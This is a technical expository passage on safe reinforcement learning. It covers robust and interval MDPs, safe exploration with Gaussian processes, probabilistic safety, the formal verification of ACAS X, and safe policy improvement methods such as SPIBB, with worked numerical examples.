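The simplest way to shrink the uncertainty set is to combine data from places that share the same unknown probability. Suppose a robot slips with the same probability on three floors of the same material, and separate records give intervals of 0.30 to 0.50, 0.20 to 0.40 and 0.25 to 0.45. If all three intervals are correct, the probability lies between 0.30 and 0.40. This narrower range requires no new data, but it depends on the floors being alike. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) generalises the method to transition probabilities that depend on several shared parameters, where each interval rules out some combinations of parameter values.

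*Factor-based* sets, also called *r-rectangular*, link states in a more specific way. In *Robust Markov Decision Process*, Goyal and Grand-Clément motivate them with medicine, where a patient's genes affect the course of a disease at every stage. The model has r unknown distributions over next states, called factors, and every state-action pair is a known mixture of them:

P(s, a, s') = Σᵢ uᵢ(s, a) wᵢ(s')

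The weights uᵢ are known, and the adversary chooses each factor wᵢ from its own set. For example, one treatment might produce a typical response 80% of the time and a poor response otherwise, while another produces each half the time. If the designer is unsure how often a poor response is fatal, the adversary must choose a single probability for both treatments and every stage of the disease.

Goyal and Grand-Clément gave an efficient algorithm for factor-model uncertainty sets. In two numerical examples, its policies had higher returns than robust policies for s-rectangular sets, both in the worst case and under the estimated model. They concluded that the factor model is less conservative.

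But their rewards depend only on the current state and action, so some rectangular set gives the same worst-case returns. Grand-Clément's later notes show that the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set containing the factor-based one does. The adversary minimizes the return by making each factor lead to the least valuable next states, and which states those are does not depend on the patient's current state. One choice of factors is therefore worst in every state, and requiring the adversary to use the same factors everywhere does not weaken it. The gains in the examples must come from the factor sets' permitting fewer distributions in each state, an advantage a designer could also get from a well-chosen rectangular set.

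Links do help when rewards also depend on the next state. The nurse's rota is a factor-based set with a single factor, and linking the clinics helps her because her bonus depends on both today's clinic and tomorrow's. But Grand-Clément proves that with such rewards, finding a policy's worst-case return is NP-hard even with one factor, and the best policy may need memory.

Another approach, the *lightning does not strike twice* model, lets the transition probabilities depart from their estimates at most k times along any one trajectory. Suppose a robot must cross ten bridges, each with a 0.1% chance of a fall when dry and 5% when icy. The worst-case chance of at least one fall is about 40% if every bridge may be icy, but about 10% if at most two may be (k = 2).

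To solve the problem, a planner adds the number of departures so far to the state, which makes k + 1 copies of every state. The resulting policy can be cautious while the adversary has departures left and bolder afterwards. *k-rectangular* sets extend the idea. They allow other kinds of links, as long as what has happened so far leaves at most k different sets of possibilities for the rest of the trip. (The letter is the same, but a limit of k departures makes a set (k + 1)-rectangular.)

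The weakness is that the planner has to know which probabilities applied at each past step. A robot that sees ice on a bridge knows this, but a shopkeeper who has a slow day can't tell whether demand shifted or she was just unlucky, and without the count she can't carry out the policy. Grand-Clément adds that k can be very large for some sets, and that how to extend general k-rectangular sets beyond a finite horizon is unclear. The designer also has to justify the limit, and can't get one directly from a record of past visits to each state.

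Bayesian uncertainty sets can be smaller than confidence regions. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) argues that a robust policy can have the same guarantee without a confidence region for the model. The guarantee only requires that the worst-case return over the set be no higher than the true return, so the set doesn't have to contain the true transition probabilities. For example, it need not cover an error that shifts probability between two equally valuable states, because that error doesn't change the return.

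In the example with next states worth 10, 5 and 0, suppose those values are known and we start with a uniform prior over distributions. After the 100 visits, the action's true value is above about 6.9 with 95% probability. The L1 formula gave a lower bound of only 5.95, partly because it is looser and partly because it covers every possible assignment of values to the next states. In a full MDP those values depend on the policy and on the set itself, so the designer has to work out the set and the values together. The 95% also depends on the prior, and a poor prior can produce a small set that is wrong.

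### Collecting data without causing accidents

All these methods make better use of existing data. The other way to shrink the set is to collect more, but the states with the fewest visits are often the ones considered too dangerous to enter.

Counting visits is also a poor way to learn about continuous systems, since a car never has the same speed and position twice. Many researchers instead use a *Gaussian process*, which is a probability distribution over functions. The designer supplies a prior mean, which is a first guess at the dynamics, and a *kernel*, which specifies how strongly the function's values at any two inputs are correlated. Data then narrow the distribution. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 everywhere at first and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. One measurement lowers the function's standard deviation to 0.10 at the same input and to 0.44 at an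 input whose correlation with it is 0.9. At an input with correlation 0.1, it stays close to 1. Unlike keeping a separate count for each state-action pair, this method uses each measurement to reduce uncertainty at similar inputs too.

An agent can use such bounds to extend the region it knows to be safe. For example, suppose a crane's load must not swing by more than 10 centimetres, and the operator knows that each extra 0.1 metres per second of speed adds at most 2 centimetres of swing. A test at 0.5 metres per second produces a swing of 4 centimetres, so every speed up to 0.8 is safe. A test at 0.8 then produces 7 centimetres, which certifies speeds up to 0.95. Further tests extend the certified range towards the true limit without ever exceeding it.

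This method misses safe speeds that lie beyond unsafe ones. If the load resonates between 1.1 and 1.4 metres per second but hangs steadily at 1.5, the crane will never test 1.5, because it cannot get there through certified speeds.

An agent that moves through the world can also get stuck in a place where nothing bad happens. Suppose a rover drives down a gentle slope into a crater and finds the sand too loose to climb out. It hasn't tipped over, but it can no longer explore anywhere else. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) therefore require that the agent remain able to return to where it started. Turchetta and colleagues (2016) combined a similar requirement with Gaussian processes, so that the agent enters a new state only if it can get there and back through states it believes to be safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) used a version for continuous systems, in which the agent explores only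 where a controller can provably bring it back towards a resting state.

Being able to return safely is a stricter requirement than being in the safe set. An agent that can always get back to a place where it can stay safely can also avoid failure forever, but the reverse doesn't hold, as the rover example shows. The return route also has to work under every model still in the uncertainty set, so an agent with little data has to stay near places it already knows are safe. As the set shrinks, more routes work under every remaining model, and the agent can go further.

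### Sampling-based safe reinforcement learning

For continuous systems, checking a policy against every function that a Gaussian process allows is generally intractable. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead check it against a finite number of samples. Their safety constraint requires each episode's expected total cost to stay below a limit d, even early in training, but it still permits an occasional accident.

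The method first draws M complete candidate models of the dynamics from the prior. Before each episode, it clips every candidate to the range consistent with the data so far. It then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward under the average model, subject to two kinds of constraint. The policy must be safe, meaning that its expected cost stays below d, with some margin, under each of the M candidates. It must also be informative enough, meaning that the total uncertainty along its expected route exceeds a threshold. If the most rewarding safe policy passes through unfamiliar states, the second constraint has no effect. Once no safe policy is informative enough, exploration ends and the agent adopts the most rewarding safe policy.

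The guarantee rests on strong assumptions about what the designer knows beforehand:

- The noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step.
- The true dynamics differ from the prior mean by at most a known amount B, on a scale that penalises both large and rapidly varying differences.
- At least one policy is safe, with room to spare, under every model that the prior allows.

Vignola and colleagues point out that safe exploration is impossible without some such knowledge, because no first action could be certified. Given these assumptions, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every episode meets the cost limit. Under further smoothness conditions, the method also stops after finitely many episodes with a nearly optimal policy. As with the crane, "optimal" means optimal only among policies the agent can reach from an initial safe policy by gradual changes, with every policy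 along the way safe by some margin.

The clipping range in the proof extends βₙ standard deviations either side of the mean, where

βₙ = B + √( 2(γₙ + 1 + ln(d′/δ)) )

Here γₙ measures the most information that the data collected by episode n could have provided, and d′ is the number of state variables. With B = 1, γₙ = 5, two state variables and δ = 0.05, the range extends 5.4 standard deviations on either side, compared with about 2 for an ordinary 95% interval at a single input. The range is wider because it has to cover all inputs and all episodes at once. If B is set too low, the range may exclude the true dynamics, and then the proof no longer applies.

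The proof also requires at least one of the M candidates to be close to the true dynamics everywhere, and the M needed for this grows exponentially with the number of state variables. As an illustration, suppose B = 1, δ = 0.05 and, for each variable, a random draw has about a 5% chance of staying as close to the prior mean as the proof requires. Then M must be about 3,300 for two variables and about 3.6 million for four. The 5% figure is optimistic. For an episode of 50 steps with two state variables, noise of 0.1, a maximum cost of 1 per step and a safety margin of 1, some candidate has to match the true dynamics to within about 0.00003. The chance of so close a match would be far below 5%, and M would have to be correspondingly larger.

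Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer samples than the theorem requires are enough in practice. They tested the method on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, with five runs of each. It met the cost limit in every episode and reached nearly optimal returns. A version that checked safety only under the average model broke the limit on both tasks, so checking the sampled models does protect against risks that the average model misses. Because the runs used so few samples, they support the method more than the theorem.

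They also tried it on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive round an obstacle of tyres, making 60 decisions a second. A set of neural networks replaced the Gaussian process, and the starting model came from recorded drives of the real car. Over three runs, the car improved on its initial policy and stayed within its cost limit, where cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions. Checking only the average estimate again led to higher costs. The proofs do not cover neural networks, so the evidence for safety here comes from the three runs.

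The method works in episodes that each begin with a reset. On hardware, a person generally has to put the system back at its starting point, as Vignola and colleagues acknowledge. The agent therefore doesn't have to find its own way back, which a rover in a crater would have to do.

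## Safety as a probability

Some systems have no safe set. In *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, Abate, Prandini and colleagues consider a building where only one room's heater can run at a time and random disturbances change every room's temperature. The disturbances follow a bell curve, so no heating policy is certain to keep the rooms within their permitted range, and the elimination algorithm would remove every state. A designer can still ask which policy is most likely to avoid failure, and how likely it is to do so.

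### The best chance of staying safe

Let pₖ(s) be the highest probability, over all policies, of staying out of the failure set for k more steps from state s. With no steps left, p₀ is 0 inside the failure set and 1 outside it. Abate and colleagues proved that a backward recursion gives the rest. Inside the failure set pₖ₊₁ is 0, and for a finite MDP its value elsewhere is

pₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s') pₖ(s')

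The action that maximizes the safety probability can depend on how many steps are left. With finitely many actions, choosing that action at every step gives a *maximally safe policy*. With infinitely many, there may be no best policy, but some policies come as close as we like to the best probability.

Suppose the corridor robot gets a push on one step in ten, at random. Its chances of avoiding the stairwell are:

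| Steps left | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.891 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.890 | 0.989 | 1 | 1 |

The elimination algorithm rejected both cell 1 and cell 2, but a designer who accepts a 2% risk can use cell 2, though not cell 1. Abate and colleagues call the set of states with a chance of staying safe of at least 1 − ε the *maximal probabilistic safe set* for that level. Here it is {3, 4} for ε = 0 and {2, 3, 4} for ε = 0.02.

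Now suppose that each step also carries a 1 in 1,000 chance that something knocks the robot down the stairs, wherever it is. The chance of surviving k steps from cell 4 is then 0.999ᵏ, which is 99% for ten steps and 37% for 1,000. Over an unlimited horizon, that chance is zero from every cell under every policy, so the designer has to choose a finite horizon to compare policies.

### Why a small risk per step can mislead

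If the robot's risk is 0.1% per step, its total risk over 1,000 independent steps is 63%. To keep the total risk at 1%, the risk per step has to be about 0.001%.

If the steps are not independent, the risk per step only loosely constrains the total risk. Suppose that at each of 1,000 steps, 0.1% of a company's robots are in the failure set. The total risk is 0.1% if the same robots fail every time, but 100% if different robots fail at every step.

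A limit on the risk of the next step also ignores later risk. A car may be too close to a wall to stop in time, yet have no chance of hitting it in the next second. The recursion avoids this mistake because pₖ(s') includes the later risk.

### Limits on expected cost

A courier robot that only maximized safety would never leave the depot. One way to make it account for deliveries as well is a *constrained MDP*, which has both a reward and a cost. The planner looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays below a limit.

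A policy can meet a limit on expected cost and still fail often. Suppose a warehouse robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step it touches a shelf, and the limit is 1 per shift. A hasty policy hits a shelf on 90% of shifts but moves away after one step, so its expected cost is 0.9. A careful policy hits a shelf on 1% of shifts but gets stuck there for 200 steps, so its expected cost is 2. The constraint permits the hasty policy and rules out the careful one.

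Abate and colleagues show that the probability of failure is the expected *maximum* over the run of an indicator that is 1 in the failure set and 0 elsewhere. A constrained MDP, by contrast, uses an expected *sum*, so it counts how long failures last and how severe they are, as well as whether they happen.

If every step in the failure set costs at least 1, the probability of failure cannot exceed the expected total cost, so limiting that cost to 0.01 guarantees a risk of at most 1%. This guarantee does not hold if costs are discounted. With γ = 0.99, a robot that is certain to fail at step 500 and then shuts down has an expected discounted cost of only 0.0066.

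The best policy in a constrained MDP may also be randomized. Suppose the courier robot's accident risk is 0.5% on the bridge and 3% on the tracks, and the owner allows an average of 1%. The robot then earns the most by crossing the tracks on a random fifth of its trips. Its average risk is 1%, but its risk on each trip across the tracks is still 3%.

### From a continuous system to an interval MDP

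Computers can carry out the recursion exactly for a finite MDP, but usually not for a continuous system. Engineers therefore build an *abstraction*, a finite model that stands in for the continuous one. They divide the state space into cells and treat each cell as one state. But the chance of moving between two cells usually depends on the exact starting point within the first cell. For example, wind is more likely to carry a drone into the next cell if the drone starts near the edge.

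An *interval MDP* handles this by giving each transition a range of probabilities. It is a robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set, so robust value iteration can solve it:

pₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ min over P in 𝒫(s,a) of Σ P(s') pₖ(s')

Suppose an action can lead to three cells, from which the chances of staying safe are 1, 0.8 and 0. The transition probabilities lie in [0.5, 0.8], [0.1, 0.4] and [0.05, 0.2]. The adversary has to give each cell at least its lower bound, which uses up 0.65. It puts as much as it can of the remaining 0.35 on the worst cell, which has room for 0.15, and the other 0.2 on the middle cell. The probabilities are then 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the chance of staying safe is

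0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.74

With the most favorable values from the same intervals, the probability of staying safe would be 0.92. Running the recursion once with the worst-case values and once with the best-case values gives a lower and an upper bound on this probability.

The worst case can also include a real opponent. *A stochastic games framework for verification and control* computes the highest probability of reaching a target safely while an adversary works against the controller. A designer can then treat the wind as random and another aircraft as hostile.

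### What carries over to the real system

In *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*, Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023) define each action by a fixed target point. An action is available in a cell only if, without noise, the controller could bring the system exactly to the target from anywhere in the cell. The next state is therefore the target plus noise, regardless of where in the cell the system started.

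They treat the distribution of the noise as unknown, so they take N samples of it, add each one to the target point and count how many of the resulting points land in each cell. A formula converts each count into an interval that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence. All the intervals have to be correct at once, and one of their tests has about 6.4 million different intervals. For 95% confidence overall, each of those can have only about an 8 in a billion chance of being wrong.

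They proved that, with at least the chosen overall confidence, the real system's chance of success is no lower than the bound computed from the interval MDP. Success here means reaching a goal without entering an unsafe region on the way. The guarantee therefore contains two probabilities, one for whether the samples were representative and one for what happens on a particular run. It needs several assumptions:

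- The dynamics are linear and known exactly, apart from the noise.
- The noise has the same distribution at every step, does not depend on earlier steps or on the state, and is the noise the designer sampled.
- The goal and the unsafe region consist of whole cells.

Badings and colleagues also treat a transition as impossible if no sample lands in the cell, so their model can leave out rare disasters. For example, an outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 73% chance of not appearing in 3,200 samples.

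In their largest test, one satellite had to dock with another while avoiding a third. They divided the six-dimensional state space into 158,125 cells and defined the same number of actions. With 3,200 noise samples, the interval MDP had 339 million transitions. Finding the available actions took about 30 minutes on a 32-core computer, and the remaining steps took about 41 minutes. With 20,000 samples, there were 560 million transitions, and the computer ran out of its 64 gigabytes of memory.

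They got around this by merging cells with similar chances of success at each step and giving the merged cell the lowest chance among its members. The result is more pessimistic but still valid, and it let them solve the larger problem. For 3,200 samples, this version guaranteed a 56% chance of success, while the controller succeeded in 74% of simulations. (They had deliberately made the noise strong.)

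In a second test, a drone had to fly to a goal through turbulence. Badings and colleagues compared the interval MDP with an ordinary MDP that treated sample frequencies as exact probabilities. The ordinary MDP predicted a much higher probability of success than its controller achieved in simulation. The interval MDP's guarantee held at every sample size they tried, and it exceeded the required 75% from 3,200 samples on. Its controller took a short, narrow route in light turbulence and a longer, safer one in heavy turbulence.

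### Tighter abstractions

For nonlinear systems, engineers often divide the noise into pieces too. They compute every state the system could reach from each cell under each piece of noise, then derive the intervals from those reachable sets. This method can allow combinations that the real system cannot produce.

Suppose half of all gusts are weak and half are strong. After a weak gust the drone ends up in cell A or B, both safe, and after a strong one it ends up in C or D, both unsafe. Its chance of staying safe is therefore 50%. But the probability interval for each of the four cells is 0 to 0.5, so the adversary can give C and D half the probability each, and the guaranteed chance of staying safe drops to zero.

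*Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) fixes this with *set-valued MDPs*. The adversary cannot change the probability of each piece of noise and can choose only among the cells reachable under that piece. In the example, this gives the correct 50%. The worst case is easy to compute because the adversary picks the worst reachable cell for each piece. The paper proves that, with the same cells and pieces, the bounds are never looser than those from intervals. The table gives the guaranteed chance of success in three of the paper's tests, averaged over 100 starting cells, and the time taken to compute it.

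| Test | Cells | Interval MDP | Set-valued MDP | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, 2 variables | 5,626 | 0.957 (17 min) | 0.984 (4.5 min) | 0.999 |
| Wheeled robot, 3 variables | 27,001 | 0.479 (7 min) | 0.707 (24 min) | 0.88–0.91 |
| Temperature in 4 rooms | 20,737 | 0.857 (1 min) | 0.975 (7 min) | 1.000 |

Gracia and Lahijanian (2026) proved in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* that the bounds from an interval MDP may not converge to the true probability as the cells shrink. In their example, the bounds on the chance of success stay at 0 and 1 however small the cells are, because some reachable sets always straddle a boundary between cells. The bounds from set-valued MDPs do converge over a finite horizon, if the noise is bounded and the dynamics are known and sufficiently smooth. In a heating test, eight rounds of refinement brought the gap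 between the set-valued MDP's bounds to within 2%, while the interval MDP's gap did not improve. The non-convergence result concerns intervals built from reachable sets, whereas those of Badings and colleagues reflect only uncertainty about the noise and so shrink as the number of samples grows.

*IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) describes a solver that is two to four times faster than earlier tools on a CPU, and orders of magnitude faster on a GPU for larger models. But the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

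### ACAS X: an optimised policy and a proof

ACAS X is the US Federal Aviation Administration's redesign of the collision avoidance system on large passenger aircraft. It gives pilots vertical instructions, such as "do not descend" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". Its designers computed the policy from an MDP with estimated probabilities that each aircraft will climb, descend or turn. According to *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for ACAS X*, the MDP has a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for each instruction, since unnecessary instructions disrupt flights. Solving the MDP produces a huge table of scores, which the system looks up and interpolates in flight.

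Such a policy is good on average if the probabilities and penalties are right, but this does not show that a particular instruction is safe. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) checked the table against a separate model without probabilities. A near collision meant coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For each instruction, they worked out the *safe region*, the positions of the other aircraft for which following the instruction prevents a near collision.

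The definition of this region refers to every future moment, so it works for a proof but is too slow to check billions of times. Jeannin and colleagues therefore derived an equivalent formula that needs only simple arithmetic. They used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to confirm that the formula matches the definition and that instructions chosen from the safe regions prevent near collisions in the model.

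They then compared the formula with the table at each of its 648,591,384,375 grid points. Assuming that pilots react after three seconds, they found about 15 billion points (2.3%) where the table's choice was not provably safe but another instruction was. The other 97.7% includes points where no instruction was provably safe, so it is not the share of situations in which ACAS X is safe.

The share was similar (2.4%) in a second comparison, which was based on pilots reacting immediately. In one case, the pilot's own aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and an oncoming aircraft 1,200 feet higher is descending just as fast. If both continue, they pass about 1,000 feet apart. But if the pilot follows the table's advice not to climb and levels off, the aircraft are within 70 feet of each other's altitude when they meet. Jeannin and colleagues report that a major cause was the table's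 inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet. The developers began improving these estimates, and discussion of such cases led to other design changes.

The check could flag safe cases and miss unsafe ones. It assumed that the pilot follows an instruction forever, although ACAS X can correct itself a few seconds later, so some of the 15 billion cases are false alarms. It covered only the grid points, but between them interpolation can select an instruction that is not the best choice at any of the surrounding points. The model also assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and no turns by either aircraft.

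Later work relaxed some of this. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) models the encounter as a game in which the other pilot makes independent decisions. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that an earlier ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human work, and automatically derives the fast formula for the safe region. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how to transfer a safety proof from the slow formula to the fast one.

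Jeannin and colleagues also discussed with the developers three ways to build the safe regions into ACAS X itself. The first was to penalise instructions outside them when computing the table, and the second was to adjust the scores in flight. Neither determines how large the penalty should be. The third was a final check, similar to a shield in computer science, that replaces an instruction outside its safe region with a safe one. This check gives a strong guarantee when the encounter fits the model, but it can help only if at least one instruction is still provably safe.

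## Improving on a baseline policy

ACAS X is a redesign of a system already in service, and most new policies also replace an old one. A hospital already has a way of choosing treatments, and a shop has a way of ordering stock, before anyone proposes a learned policy. Managers often worry most that the new policy will do worse than the old one. A good worst-case return doesn't rule this out, because the old policy may do even better.

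"Policy improvement" has three meanings in this literature. In policy iteration, it is the step that switches to the actions with the best values under the current policy. Wiesemann and colleagues use "policy improvement problem" for the search for the best worst-case return. In *safe policy improvement*, the goal is a policy that, with high probability, has at least as high a return as a trusted baseline policy, or falls short by at most a stated amount. "Safe" here refers only to expected return, so the improved policy can still enter a failure set.

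### Comparing two policies under the same model

Suppose a courier's usual route passes through a market where she earns, on average, somewhere between 0 and 10 a day. A new route passes through the same market and adds a stop that always earns her 1. A test that compares the new route's worst case, 1, with the old route's best case, 10, rejects the new route, even though it earns her exactly 1 more whatever she earns at the market. The old route would fail the same test against itself, because its worst case is 0 and its best case is 10.

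Looking only at the worst case can cause the opposite mistake. If the courier could also stay at home and earn a guaranteed 2, a robust planner would choose to stay at home over taking either route. But if the market is worth 10, staying at home earns 8 less than her usual route.

Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, avoid both mistakes by evaluating the two policies under the same model. With b for the baseline, they look for

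max over π of ( min over P in 𝒫 of [ R(π, P) − R(b, P) ] )

The result is never negative, because the planner can always keep the baseline and score 0. So if the uncertainty set contains the true model, the chosen policy is at least as good as the baseline. In the paper's version of the courier's problem, the new policy has a worst case of −9 and the baseline has a best case of +10, yet the new policy is better by 1 under every model.

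With (s,a)-rectangular sets, a planner never needs to randomise to get the best worst-case return, but may need to randomise to get the best guaranteed gain over a baseline, as in this example adapted from Petrik and colleagues. A farmer usually drives to market with her ordinary stock, and doesn't know whether the road is open.

| Plan | Income if the road is open | Income if it is closed | Guaranteed gain |
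|---|---|---|---|
| Market with the usual stock (baseline) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Market with better stock | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Stay in the village | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Flip a coin between the two new plans | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Each new plan beats the baseline in one case and only matches it in the other. Choosing between the plans by coin flip beats the baseline by half a unit on average in both cases.

Petrik and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, even when the uncertainty set is rectangular and the task is only to find the worst-case gain of one given policy. The difficulty comes from states where both policies take the same action. The adversary must choose one set of transition probabilities there for both policies, so a bad outcome lowers both returns. Which policy loses more depends on how often each one reaches that state, which in turn depends on the adversary's choices in other states.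 The Bellman equation fails for much the same reason in the street trader's problem.

The problem is easier when the planner knows exactly what happens under the baseline's actions. The baseline's return is then a fixed number, so maximising the guaranteed gain is the same as solving an ordinary robust MDP. Petrik and colleagues turn this into an approximation by treating the baseline's transition estimates as exact even when they aren't. They argue that these estimates tend to be the best available, because the data often come from running the baseline, and that errors often affect both policies alike and cancel, as with the courier's market.

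The approximation can fail when the errors don't cancel. If the baseline's action is worth 10 but a poor sample gives an estimate of 6, a planner will switch to an alternative worth a certain 7 and lose 3. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) also object, in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, that if the baseline sometimes tries every action in every state, the approximation treats the whole model as exact and removes all protection against error.

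Petrik and colleagues tested the approximation on a grid that represents customers of a website, with one axis for their stage in the interaction and the other for their satisfaction. The baseline policy did not depend on satisfaction. With few samples, a policy computed as if the estimated model were correct could be much worse than the baseline, while the approximation reliably improved on it. The approximation worked even though the first of its two justifications did not apply, since the data came from a random policy and covered the baseline's actions no better than others.

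In the second test, a battery owner buys and sells energy. The physics of the battery is well understood, so the only uncertainty is in how prices move between ten levels, instead of in all 1,000 state-action pairs. The owner's actions also don't affect how prices move, and this is when a comparison under one model helps most. The approximation did best in most cases, though the averages are over only five runs.

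### Testing a candidate on separate data

A planner can also compare policies without estimating any transition probabilities. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, ask the user for a minimum acceptable return, such as the baseline's, and a permitted error probability δ. Their algorithm then takes four steps:

1. Put a fifth of the recorded trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
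2. Search the training set for the policy that should perform best among those likely to pass the test.
3. Use the test set to compute a lower bound on this candidate's return that holds with probability 1 − δ.
4. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the minimum, and otherwise report that there is no solution.

The third step has to estimate the return of a policy that nobody has run. It does this by *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to records that the candidate would have produced more often. Suppose a shop emails a coupon to 20% of its customers at random, and the candidate policy would email 80%. Each record with a coupon then counts 0.8/0.2 = 4 times, and each record without one counts 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 times. If 10 of 20 customers with a coupon bought something, and 16 of 80 without, the estimated sales per customer are

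(10 × 4 + 16 × 0.25) / 100 = 0.44

compared with 0.26 under the current policy. With 100 customers, a 95% lower bound from a t-test is about 0.24, so the candidate fails. With 200 customers and the same proportions, the bound is about 0.30 and the candidate passes.

Long sequences of decisions are a problem because the weights multiply. If the shop decides afresh each week for ten weeks, a customer who happened to get a coupon every time has a weight of about a million. Only one customer in ten million does, so most datasets contain no such customer, and in the few that do, that customer dominates. Laroche and colleagues cite a result showing that the amount of data these methods need can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

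The separate test set matters because a search through many policies will usually find one that looks good by luck. If each of 20 bad policies had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. Here only one candidate is tested, and it is chosen using only the training set.

Thomas and colleagues computed the lower bound in three ways. A concentration inequality relies on no false assumptions but gives a very conservative bound. The t-test assumes that the average estimate follows a bell curve, and a bootstrap method estimates its distribution by resampling the data. In the mountain car problem, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to leave a valley. With the concentration inequality, the algorithm never changed the policy when it had 50 trajectories, but it did with 900. Choosing candidate policies more carefully reduced the number needed to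 400. An incremental version of the algorithm that used the bootstrap could improve the policy with as few as 50.

Error rates were below 0.6% in mountain car, where 5% was permitted, and there were no errors in a small gridworld or in a marketing problem based on a large company's data. However, the marketing curves average only ten trials, and a method with a 5% error rate per trial would make no errors in ten trials 60% of the time.

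A company may want to repeat the procedure as new data arrive. The original paper stated that the chance of ever accepting a bad policy was at most 2δ, however many rounds there were. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ for k rounds. With δ = 0.05, the bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds, so a company that retrains daily would have no guarantee within three weeks. Keeping the bound at 5% over 100 rounds requires δ = 0.0005.

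### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

The test accepts or rejects a whole policy. A candidate that is clearly better for most customers can fail because the data say little about the rest. Laroche and colleagues instead decide state by state, using a method they call *SPIBB*, for "safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping". (Bootstrapping here means relying on the baseline, and has nothing to do with resampling.)

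The algorithm first estimates an MDP from the observed frequencies and counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the data. For every pair with fewer than N samples, where N is a threshold the designer chooses, the new policy copies the baseline's probability of taking that action. In each state, it puts all the remaining probability on the action with the highest estimated value among those with at least N samples. Since changing one state's action affects the values of other states, the algorithm recomputes the values and repeats this step until the policy stops changing.

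Suppose a doctor gives patients of a certain type drug A 80% of the time and drug B 20% of the time. The records contain 160 patients on A, which has an estimated value of 5, and 40 on B, which has an estimated value of 7.

| Threshold N | Drugs with too few samples | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Neither | B for everyone |
| 50 | B | A for 80%, B for 20% |
| 200 | A and B | A for 80%, B for 20% |

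B looks better, but with a threshold of 50, its 40 patients are too few to act on. The rule keeps B's share at 20%, so the other 80% must go to A. With two actions, the policy changes only in states where both have enough samples. With three or more, it can also change where only one is short of samples. If the doctor had used A for 60%, B for 30% and C for 10%, and only C were short of samples, 10% of patients would still get C and the other 90% would get whichever of A and B looked better.

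The rule copies bad actions as well as good ones. If B's estimated value were 3 instead of 7, a doctor with a threshold of 50 would still have to give B to 20% of patients. Laroche and colleagues therefore tried a relaxed version, in which the baseline's probability is only an upper limit for a poorly sampled action, so here everyone would get A. The relaxed version has no safety proof, but it did better than the strict one in most of their experiments, including in the worst runs.

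That may be because a competent baseline tends to choose good actions, so the ones it rarely takes are usually worse than average. When Laroche and colleagues collected the data with a random policy instead, the strict version did slightly better.

### What the guarantee requires

For the strict version, Laroche and colleagues proved that the new policy's return falls short of the baseline's by at most ζ, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

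ζ = ( 4V / (1 − γ) ) · √( (2/N) · ln( 2mk · 2ᵐ / δ ) ) − G

Here V is a limit on the size of any return, m and k are the numbers of states and actions, and G is the new policy's gain over the baseline in the estimated model. A larger threshold makes the first term smaller but leaves fewer places where the policy can change.

The main test was a grid of 25 cells with four actions. The agent moved in the direction it chose 75% of the time and otherwise slipped. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching the far corner, discounted with γ = 0.95. The baseline had a return of 0.4, and the best possible return was 0.6. With δ = 0.05 and a threshold of 20 samples per pair, the first term of ζ is about 128, although no return in this grid can exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would require a threshold of about 33 million samples per pair.

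*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) quotes a later bound that replaces the factor 2ᵐ with one that grows only as the square of the number of states. If the dependence on ζ is unchanged, this reduces the 33 million to about 18 million. The requirement is still far too large to meet, because most of it comes from the discount factor and the small permitted loss.

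The evidence that SPIBB works with small thresholds is therefore experimental. Laroche and colleagues repeated the grid test 100,000 times with fresh data and measured the average return over the worst 1% of runs. With thresholds from 5 to 20, both versions of SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline in almost every setting. The main exception was the strict version with a low threshold and only ten recorded trajectories.

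Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data beat the baseline on average but often produced terrible policies, sometimes even with large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the data. If an action was tried only once and the agent happened to slip towards the goal, the action looks certain to lead there, and an optimiser will build a policy around it.

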